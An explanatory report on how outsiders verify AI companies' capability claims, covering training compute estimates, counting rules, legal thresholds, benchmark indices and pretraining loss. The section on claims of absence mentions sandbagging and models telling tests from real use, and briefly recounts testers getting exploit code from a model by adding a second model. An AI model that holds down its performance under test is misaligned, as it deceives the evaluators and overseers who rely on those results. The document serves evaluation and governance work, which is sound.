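# Third-Party Verification of AI Model Capabilities

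## What it means to verify a capability claim

Third-party verification of AI capabilities means that someone outside an AI company checks the company's *capability claims*, which are statements about what a model can do, cannot do, or can do only below some threshold. Companies make these claims with nearly every major release, usually in a system card, a document on the model's behaviour and risks. They use some claims to advertise the model, such as that it leads a coding benchmark, and others to reassure people, such as that it falls short of the skill needed to design a new weapon. Laws, safety commitments and purchasing decisions increasingly depend on these claims.

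Verifying a claim means gaining justified confidence in a statement that somebody else has made. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside scrutiny of the leading developers, distinguishes verification from *evaluation*, which covers any measurement of a model or a company. An evaluator can measure a model about which nobody has claimed anything, and a verifier can confirm a figure for computing power without running the model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. It adds that the check must not compromise the system's security or the developer's proprietary information, a condition that causes much of the practical difficulty.

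The word "justified" matters most in this definition. Evidence justifies confidence in a claim when it would probably have looked different had the claim been false. A press release is weak evidence because the company could have issued it whether or not the claim was true. A result that an independent tester obtained on questions the developer had never seen is much stronger. Verifying a claim is also useful only if the claim is informative. As Brundage and colleagues point out, the public would learn very little from confirmation that a company "thought about safety" before a release.

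### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the current limit of ability. It is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength, or *weight*. Developers do not program its skills by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the network works through examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, until the layers represent patterns that nobody specified in advance.

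A model processes most of its text during *pretraining*. Developers assemble an enormous body of data and train the network to repeatedly predict the next fragment of it. The resulting raw model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Developers grade it by *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen.

*Post-training* is everything that developers do to a model after pretraining. They may train it on examples of good answers, and they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems and write code, and notes that pretraining loss does not depend on it at all. The gains that pretraining loss misses can be large. Lorica (2026), in *The Case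 Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Reinforcement learning supplied much of the difference, which a verifier who examined only the pretrained models would have missed.

Throughout this process, developers save *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model at particular moments. Test results from a checkpoint saved three weeks before release apply only to that checkpoint. Developers may also keep variants with minimal safety training, which matter to testers because they might otherwise mistake a refusal for an inability. Finally, developers deploy the model by putting its weights into a product along with standing instructions, tools such as a web browser, and filters that screen users' requests and the model's responses.

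"The model" can therefore mean the raw model, a checkpoint, a variant, the finished weights or the product, and a claim can be true of one and false of another. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic released one set of weights under two names, as its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes. Fable went to the public with filters that passed queries on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos went to a small group of vetted users with some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows the same arrangement still in place in November.

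The September versions, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, show the size of the difference. They have identical weights, but on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 demanding technical tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the gap alone is statistically borderline, but Anthropic attributed it in a footnote to tasks where its cybersecurity filters had intervened. The software blogger paddo (2026) observed in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that none of the 66 tasks involved cybersecurity, so the filters had fired on harmless work, which Opus 4.8 then did less well. On two other benchmarks, Anthropic counted such interventions as zeros, so a product's score can also depend on how the developer scores them.

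Both figures are valid. A business choosing software needs the lower one because it describes the product the business will get. An official worried about stolen weights needs the higher one and, ideally, a third for the weights without safeguards.

### Four kinds of claim and the evidence each needs

"Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0" is a claim about a **test score**, the easiest kind of claim to check. The verifier needs the tasks, the scoring rule, the exact configuration, the number of attempts and the logs, and can then rerun the test. Confirming the score does not verify any broader claim about the model's capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world.

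A claim that a model has a dangerous ability needs a demonstration. Anthropic, for example, judged in its *System Card* (2026) for the September models that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known chemical or biological weapon. One solid demonstration can establish such a claim, provided it shows that the person could not have done as well without the model. A fluent answer about pathogens is weak evidence if the same facts are available in a library. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, describes a stronger test, in which novices simulate the core steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and the testers measure how much the model raises their success rate.

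Claims of **absence** are much harder to verify, because no number of failed attempts can prove them and a single success refutes them. One such claim is that a model could not help a novice develop a biological weapon. In 2025 several developers found that they could not rule out this possibility for their models, and released them with additional safeguards. To support a claim of absence, a verifier must show that capable people with good tools made many serious attempts to draw out the model's best performance, a process called *elicitation*, and still failed. The verifier must also have some reason to think that neither the developer nor the model was deliberately holding performance down, which is called *sandbagging*. This is a practical concern because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real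 use.

Failed attempts are limited evidence that a model lacks a capability. As paddo recounts, security testers at Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours and 6,500 requests trying to get working attack code out of Fable 5.1 alone and got none. When they added a second, weaker model, they got four working exploits. If they had stopped before adding it, an honest report of their failure would have wrongly suggested that Fable could not be used to produce working exploits.

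A test can set an upper bound on a model's ability only while the model still fails it. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that such tests are becoming scarce just as companies justify releases partly by upper bounds on risk. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for the nonprofit evaluator METR, reports that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they grow.

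To verify a claim that a model sits **below a threshold**, the verifier must also decide how test results relate to that threshold. Some laws set thresholds as an amount of training compute, but company policies tend to describe theirs in words. In the same system card, Anthropic judged, with some stated uncertainty, that its model fell short of "CB-2", the point at which it could functionally replace the rare expert talent needed to develop novel weapons. No test measures "functionally replace" directly. The verifier has to check the results, the reasoning that leads from them to the verdict, and whether the margin below the threshold is larger than the measurement error.

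### Why capability is harder to check than compute

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, leaves physical evidence and records, including chips, power use, invoices and job logs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes compute as both detectable and quantifiable, and *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic ranking it "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". Capability, by contrast, is a disposition that shows only under the right test. Months of testing can miss a skill because nobody found the prompt, tool or extra training that would have brought it out. The Board judges current techniques for reading a model's inner workings inadequate for verification, and notes that many properties of these models are hard to verify even for the people who built them.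 A company with honest staff and complete records can therefore still be wrong about what its model can do.

### Who does the checking

People use "evaluation", "audit" and "assessment" loosely. Four arrangements differ in who does the work, what they see and who can insist on it.

| Arrangement | Who checks | What they can see | Who decides that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The developer's own staff | Potentially everything | The developer |
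| Third-party testing | An evaluator independent of the developer | Often only the model's outputs, sometimes more | The evaluator, if public access is enough; otherwise the developer must agree |
| Audit | An independent body working to a stated standard | Non-public records, systems and staff, as well as test results | The developer, by choice or under a legal duty |
| Inspection | A public authority | Whatever the law entitles it to demand | The authority |

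Developers who assess their own models have the most access to them but also the worst incentives. Brundage and colleagues point to groupthink in close teams and to commercial pressure on safety staff to narrow their questions or sign off early to meet a launch date. Outside testers at the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have found safety issues before release, which developers then addressed. Both are government bodies, but their testing still counts as third-party testing because it depends on the developer's consent. It would become inspection only if they could compel it.

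An outside tester can sometimes do useful work with no special access. When users complained in July that Fable 5 had become less capable, the benchmarking group BridgeBench reran its tests and, according to paddo, took a day to show that the weights were unchanged and that a filter was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Questions about unreleased models or a company's internal research require more access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive non-public information about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own work. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose this, so readers at least know how much they are relying on METR's word. METR was making an estimate rather than holding Anthropic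 to a standard, so the assessment is not quite an audit as the table defines it.

Terms in this field are not standardized, so readers should check how each document defines them. For example, *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves "audit" for checks on the technology and uses "assurance" for checks that also cover the company's processes, partly because "audit" suggests punishment after the fact.

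The arrangements work best in layers. Brundage and colleagues give the example of milk, which farmers and cooperatives test raw, processing plants test again on arrival, and government regulators sample at random along the supply chain, so one check may catch contamination that another missed. Anthropic has proposed something similar for figures it now reports about itself, such as the share of its research that AI performs. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to give embedded outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams and have them monitor the same figures.

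### Who relies on verified claims

Regulators need verified claims to know whether a company has complied with a rule, and customers need them because few can examine a frontier model themselves. If something later goes wrong, a hospital or ministry can also use a credible outside report as evidence that it took reasonable care. The need is more acute for insurers. Brundage and colleagues report that some exclude AI-related harms altogether because they have no standardised data for setting prices.

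More recently, rival companies have become an audience for capability claims. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. A company that holds back under such a scheme loses ground to any competitor whose figures are false, so the scheme works only as well as outsiders can check those figures.

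States face that problem with less trust and higher stakes. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns of an AI arms race that trusted verification could help prevent. Competing governments are unlikely to open their laboratories to one another, so Brundage and colleagues suggest independent auditors as intermediaries. A rival state needs more confidence in a claim than a customer does, because it has to assume that the other side will cheat wherever it can, while a customer mostly has to guard against error and exaggeration.

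### The questions a verifier must answer

Whoever the user is, the work raises the same questions, in roughly this order:

1. What exactly does the claim assert, and about which object: a checkpoint, the finished weights or the product?
2. What do the records of training compute establish, and what do they leave open?
3. Which measure would separate a true claim from a false one?
4. Who should do the checking, and who pays them?
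5. What access to the model, the records and the staff does the check require?
6. Did the testers draw out the model's best performance, and could the developer or the model have held it down?
7. What can the evaluator publish without handing the company's methods to its competitors, and can it prove a result while revealing less?
8. If the company refuses, who has the legal power to insist, and the skilled staff to make use of it?
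9. How much confidence does the finished report justify, and what change to the model would put it out of date?

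## Checking training compute, and why it does not settle capability

Training compute is easier to check than capability and used to be a fair guide to it, which is why several laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. It is now a weaker guide, so an outsider may learn little about a model's abilities even when the developer reports its training compute accurately.

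### Two ways to calculate it

A verifier who knows the model's design can use this formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per weight for each token. One multiplication and one addition are used to make the network's prediction, and about four more operations are used to calculate how to adjust the weight. A model with 400 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion operations, or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

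The calculation counts only active weights because many current models use only part of the network for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. If the model above had 1.2 trillion weights in total, a verifier who used that number would get three times the correct answer.

The other calculation starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Suppose a developer runs 30,000 chips for 100 days, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so assume they achieve 40% of that peak. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the chips perform about 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP) in total.

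According to leaked data cited in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news site Transformer, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 peaks at about 3.1 × 10^14 operations a second. If the chips ran at a third of their peak, training GPT-4 took a little over 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The utilisation is a guess, but the total stays above 10^25 unless utilisation fell below about 16%. The closer a model is to the threshold being checked, the more precise a verifier's estimate needs to be.

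The two methods are most useful together. If a developer declares 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP based on the model's design, but its logs show 30,000 H100s busy for 100 days, the estimate from the hardware is nearly three times the declared figure. The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as poor utilisation or a failed first attempt, and the verifier can ask for records that would confirm it.

### Where the numbers come from

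Each term has its own evidence, and most of the good evidence sits inside the company.

| Term | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Purchase records, cloud bills, site visits | Which chips worked on this model |
| Peak speed | The manufacturer's specifications | The number format used; many chips run about twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic |
| Utilisation | Workload logs, power use | How much of the activity was useful arithmetic |
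| Time | Job logs, dates of saved checkpoints | Restarts and idle periods |
| Active parameters | The model's configuration files; from outside, its price and speed | From outside, a wide margin of error |
| Training tokens | Logs of the data fed to the model | Where the data came from, and what it cost to make |

Financial records show the scale of a company's computing but are poor evidence of how much went into one model. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of the research group Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The 10^26 run in the example above would use 72 million chip-hours, which at an assumed $2 an hour comes to $144 million, or about 1.4% of that quarter's spending. Chip counts have the same weakness. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026)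 estimates the world's AI computing power at around 20 million H100-equivalents, and 30,000 H100s would be 0.15% of that.

Physical measurements can help check what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the electric current that a chip drew while idle, answering queries and training. A statistical model fitted only to the permitted kinds of work classified almost all of the training as something else. The sensor sits outside the chip, so an inspector would not have to rely on the operator's software, but the method needs a trustworthy recording of the permitted work for comparison. It would be most useful for checking a claim that a data centre is doing no training. It does not show which model the operator is training, or how much compute has gone into it so far.

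### What belongs in the count

Even with perfect records, two honest people could report different training compute totals for the same model if they follow different conventions about what to count. The simplest convention counts only pretraining and post-training. Epoch AI uses it for its own estimates, but notes in an article written with policy writers at Google DeepMind that it omits a lot.

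*Synthetic data* is text that one model generates for another to train on. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, generating it took about a quarter of the pretraining budget. The EU's AI Act counts this compute, but President Biden's 2023 executive order did not. In *distillation*, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the usual count includes only the student's training. Reinforcement learning is normally counted, but it often depends on separate *reward models* that grade the main model's attempts. Building these takes a good deal of compute, which the usual counts leave out.

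In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) would count discarded runs, teacher models and data generation, because all of this work helps to produce the final model. The Frontier Model Forum's guidelines leave out discarded branches and count only end-to-end training, which Casper and colleagues regard as a loophole. Their main example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose developers reported a direct cost of under $6 million. That figure left out the cost of the stronger model from which V3 had learned.

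The choice of counting rule can decide whether a law applies. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining, a quarter of that amount for synthetic data and a fifth of it for reinforcement learning, the total is just above the 10^26 threshold, but pretraining alone is well below it.

Casper and colleagues would let a developer leave out the compute behind open models and datasets that it downloaded for free. The developer could also leave out compute used for work that only reduces risk to society, since counting safety work would discourage it. They also accept estimates where exact figures can't be obtained. The developer would produce an itemised report that justifies each estimate and exemption, and an auditor could check it line by line. This seems the most workable answer to the dispute, because a verifier who has the items can recalculate the total under whichever rule applies.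 A single total can't be compared with others unless its counting rule is stated.

### A proposal for audited disclosures

The checks described so far cover one model at a time. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes auditing everything a company does with its chips, so that the company can prove it has moved computing power away from making models more capable. Dean and Larsen wrote it for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and wants to slow it.

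The company would log every job on its chips, with the type of chip, the hours used, the person or account responsible and, for research jobs, the code and data. It would convert the hours into a common unit, such as H100-hours, and sort the jobs by purpose using both AI and human reviewers. It would publish each purpose's share of the total, perhaps every two weeks. In the proposal's example, 64% goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers, 4% to other research, and most of the rest to idle chips and misuse filters. The company would also describe a random sample of the projects it had classed as unrelated to capabilities. A third-party auditor would check the disclosure and report any discrepancies it could not resolve.

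Dean and Larsen think the basic version is too weak to verify a slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to misreport. They argue that extra auditing measures could cut the error to about 6% even then. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any particular detail, so the 6% is best treated as an untested target.

Even if the figure is right, it may be too coarse for some uses. If it means 6% of all the company's compute, and the company has the equivalent of a million H100s, the uncertainty covers 60,000 chips, enough for two runs of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. An audit of that accuracy could confirm that a company had cut its capabilities research from two thirds of its compute to a fifth, but not that no large training run had taken place.

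*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that almost any scheme for slowing AI development would need disclosures of this kind, because restrictions on a company's monitored computers do little if it has others that nobody monitors. Anthropic has begun publishing a measure of how it allocates its compute, and an auditor could check those figures.

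### Why lawmakers chose 10^25 and 10^26

Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold is 10^25 in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in California's current law.

In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues explain the appeal of compute thresholds. Performance rose with compute, with occasional surprises, and no developer could train a leading model without large amounts of it. Compute can also be measured, whereas deciding whether a model is dangerous takes judgement. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, which gives a regulator some warning, and an outsider can check it afterwards. A high threshold also exempts universities and small companies, which can't afford training runs of that size.

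These are reasons for having a compute threshold, but they don't justify a particular power of ten, and neither the European nor the American threshold marks a point at which models become dangerous. GPT-4, the best-known model of 2023, was trained with an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly, which is above the European threshold and well below the American one. Europe's rule therefore covered models of a kind that already existed, while the American rule was aimed mainly at their successors.

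Training compute was also a more accurate proxy for capability when the EU drafted its law. Epoch AI estimates that pretraining then made up 90% to 99% of training compute, and more pretraining consistently produced a stronger model.

### How capability came apart from compute

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, through better data, network designs and training procedures. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses an older estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts many tests on a common scale and estimates a factor of about six.

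At those rates, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today becomes cheaper as follows:

| | At threefold a year | At sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| After one year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| After two years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |

At sixfold, the compute needed for the capability drops below the EU's threshold after about 15 months. At threefold, it takes about 25 months. The two estimates put the date less than a year apart, and a law fixed at either number will fail to cover the capability soon afterwards.

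Rules on large training runs would do little to stop this progress. Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would still have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used for GPT-2 (2019), or on eight H100s. The published papers leave out failed experiments, so the research took more compute than they report, but even a much larger total would be small compared with the compute used to train a frontier model. An inspector who watches only for very large runs will miss most of the research that makes such runs unnecessary.

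Post-training has further weakened the link between training compute and capability. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1-high, an OpenAI model that it believes was built on GPT-4o by adding reasoning training and more compute for each answer. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and o1-high scored 77%. Epoch AI guesses that the extra training used less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, and that spending the same compute on more pretraining would have made almost no difference. A total that adds pretraining and post-training FLOP together gives them equal weight.

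Ranking models by training compute can even put them in the wrong order. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was the stronger model. Epoch AI expected later GPT models to use more compute again, so this may have been temporary, while post-training offered unusually large gains for little compute. Giving a model web search or the ability to run code also improves its performance without additional training.

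In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high, and that algorithmic progress had dominated recent capability growth, although compute remained "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. According to a LessWrong user in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic later clarified that the FLOP figure includes reinforcement learning.

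"Most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training runs from public information and replied in the same thread, thinks the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26.

Nesov's correction shows how an outside estimate can go wrong. Nesov first put the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 series at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, based partly on the model's price and what it might cost to run. The design formula gives the same figure for 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter. After Kaplan's article, Nesov revised the assumptions to about 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 7.3 × 10^25. Together, the two changes cut the estimate to about a quarter and moved it below the American threshold. Prices and running costs fit both estimates about equally well, depending on how efficiently Anthropic uses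 its chips, and only the company's records could show which is closer.

Anthropic had made a similar correction in March 2025, when it told a writer that Claude Sonnet 3.7 would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to a note on Simon Willison's blog (2025).

### Effective compute

One response is to adjust the compute count for better methods. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some baseline year. If a developer's methods are six times as efficient as those of the baseline year, a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. In principle, a threshold set in effective compute would keep pace with improvements in methods.

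The multiplier is the hard part to determine. Developers measure it by training models with the old and new methods and comparing how much compute each needs to reach the same result, often the same pretraining loss. The ratio depends on the baseline and result the developer chose, and on the size of the test. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a mixture of experts improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. With those factors, the run of 5 × 10^25 above would have an effective compute of either 5.5 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26. A verifier who could run only the small test would wrongly place the model below a 10^26 threshold.

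Checking raw compute requires invoices, logs and some arithmetic. To check effective compute, the verifier also has to know what the developer changed in its data, network design and training procedure. The verifier must then either rerun the comparisons at a realistic scale or examine the developer's own experiments. The details of these changes are among the secrets that companies guard most closely. If the comparison rests on pretraining loss, the multiplier also excludes gains from post-training.

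Verifying effective compute is roundabout. The verifier would have to measure how well models perform and convert the results into notional FLOP, which a law would then treat as a stand-in for performance. Effective compute is still useful to a developer that wants to forecast its next model from its last. But for outsiders, it loses most of the advantage of raw compute, which they can check without knowing anything about the company's methods.

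### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds concede much of this. Pistillo and colleagues describe a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and they want lawmakers to update it regularly. Epoch AI, despite its criticisms, expects the strongest capabilities to keep appearing in the models on which developers use the most compute. On this view, compute is only needed to identify models worth testing, and flagging a harmless one just leads to an unnecessary evaluation.

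The more serious mistake is to let a dangerous model through. Going by Kaplan's disclosure, the existing threshold of 10^26 would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some at the frontier. The existing European threshold of 10^25 probably still catches the leading models. Nesov's revised guess for the Opus 4 series is seven times higher than that, and GPT-4 had already passed it in 2023. So the defenders' case holds up reasonably well if the aim is to find the strongest current models and the European threshold is used.

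A compute threshold works much less well if the aim is to find every model with a particular dangerous ability. At the speeds assumed earlier, 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,000 chips for 100 days. After two years of sixfold annual progress, about 800 chips could produce the same ability in the same time. The world's 20 million H100-equivalents could form nearly 700 clusters of the larger size, which is a manageable number to watch, or 25,000 of the smaller. Lowering the threshold to keep up would bring in a growing number of harmless models and small developers, and sparing them was one reason to use compute.

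Progress could be slower than that, and small developers may not know the leaders' methods. Nesov similarly argues that if the original Fable 5 needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it still takes 10^26 FLOP, and matching its more capable successors takes more. Monitoring large clusters would then give some warning of the next dangerous capability, even as older ones spread to clusters too small to be monitored. How long the warning lasts depends on how quickly efficient methods leak or get rediscovered, which compute records don't show.

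Regulators could also apply the filter to companies instead of models, as Epoch AI suggests. A developer that spends $10 billion a quarter on computing is easy to find, and it would stay under scrutiny however few FLOP went into any one model. For the largest companies, this approach would remove most disputes about distillation and discarded runs. It would not catch a small company with 800 chips and two-year-old methods, so a regulator would have to test that company's model directly.

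## Choosing a measure of capability that outsiders can check

Anyone who tests a model directly must first decide what to measure. The main candidates are an index that combines many benchmarks, pretraining loss, the length of the tasks a model can complete, and a pass-or-fail test for one dangerous ability. They differ in who can calculate them, how a developer could distort them, and how soon they stop distinguishing strong models from stronger ones.

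### Benchmark indices

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and most benchmarks have short useful lives. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, came out in 2020. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it that year, GPT-4 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. No model can honestly get much above 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. MMLU is now *saturated*, meaning that strong models all score near the ceiling, so it is hard to tell from their scores which is better.

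An index gets round this by joining benchmarks of different difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, give each model a single number for capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. They estimate all these numbers together from existing scores, covering about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. Leaving aside marks for lucky guesses, the relationship is an S-curve:

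expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

On a benchmark with a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 2, models with capabilities of 2 and 4 would score 50% and 88%, a gap of 38 questions in every hundred. Models with capabilities of 6 and 8 are just as far apart in capability, but they would score 98.2% and 99.8%, a gap of one or two questions. A harder benchmark would separate them, and the formula puts the results of both benchmarks on one scale, so two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

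Anyone can calculate an index like this from published scores, and Epoch AI maintains a public one, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimated Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with an interval from about 151.5 to 158.4, so a gap of two or three points is weak evidence that one model is more capable than another. Anthropic has its own version, which mixes public benchmarks with internal ones, according to a page of notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Outsiders can't recalculate Anthropic's scores because they haven't seen the internal tests.

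The easiest way to game an index is to train on its benchmarks, and this training can happen by accident when the questions are on the public internet. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from public software projects, because the scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark was in a model's training data. Combining many benchmarks reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. An index also needs at least one benchmark that is still hard for the best models. Because an index is a single number, two models with the same score could differ greatly in a particular area, such as biology.

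### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss doesn't depend on a supply of unsolved problems. The evaluator gives the raw model a text it has not seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

N is the number of tokens, and p₁, p₂ and so on are those probabilities. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes the same steps, taking the negative natural logarithm of each probability and then averaging. Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, so the loss is 1.15. A model that gave the first three tokens the same probabilities but the last one 0.2 would have a loss of 0.98. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss, here 3.2 and 2.7, which is roughly the number of equally likely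 options the model is choosing between. "Log-perplexity" is another name for loss.

There is good evidence that loss tracks ability under controlled conditions. Du et al. (2024) compared models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of data, and found that those with the same loss did equally well on a range of tasks. Some abilities appeared only once loss fell below a certain point. But the models in each comparison shared a data source, a network design and a *tokenizer* (the program that splits text into tokens), all of which differ between rival companies' models.

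### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that a model's intelligence comes mostly from learning to predict text, and that other methods mainly harness it. This argument is the reason for the proposal, described earlier, to base common limits partly on loss.

Pachocki also published the losses of OpenAI's own models on a sample of the company's code kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a later model, which began producing groundbreaking mathematics. By the formula, the typical probability the models gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

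*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of the 13 published models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, a developer would reach that range in five or six months at the new rate and in roughly three years at the old one, so companies choosing a limit would want to know whether the acceleration is real.

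The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, possibly without correcting for it, and that OpenAI admits the test text is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, because developers now train more heavily on code and OpenAI measured loss on code. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely. Outsiders can't settle the question because they don't have the test text.

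Kaplan replied for Anthropic in December with a curve running from the first Claude to the company's most capable internal model. In the reply, Kaplan praises loss as a research tool but objects to basing a limit on it. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) sets out Kaplan's three reasons: loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift the number by changing the training mix or the test format, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

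Kaplan supports the first objection with OpenAI's own losses, set beside scores on Anthropic's index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but their scores are 15.5 points apart. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the stronger o3 through. Anthropic's models show the same pattern less clearly. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. If Anthropic's index is about as precise as Epoch AI's, the difference between 130 and 133 could be noise, but the gaps between the OpenAI models are too large for that. Nobody outside Anthropic can recalculate these scores, but o1 also far outscored GPT-4o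 on the public science test discussed earlier.

According to Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), Kaplan concludes that loss usually indicates the minimum a model can do but does not set a maximum. This makes loss less useful as a safety measure, because most safety claims are meant to reassure. A low loss indicates that a raw model could become very capable with the right post-training, but a high loss is much weaker evidence that it couldn't.

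### How much would a limit on loss leave open?

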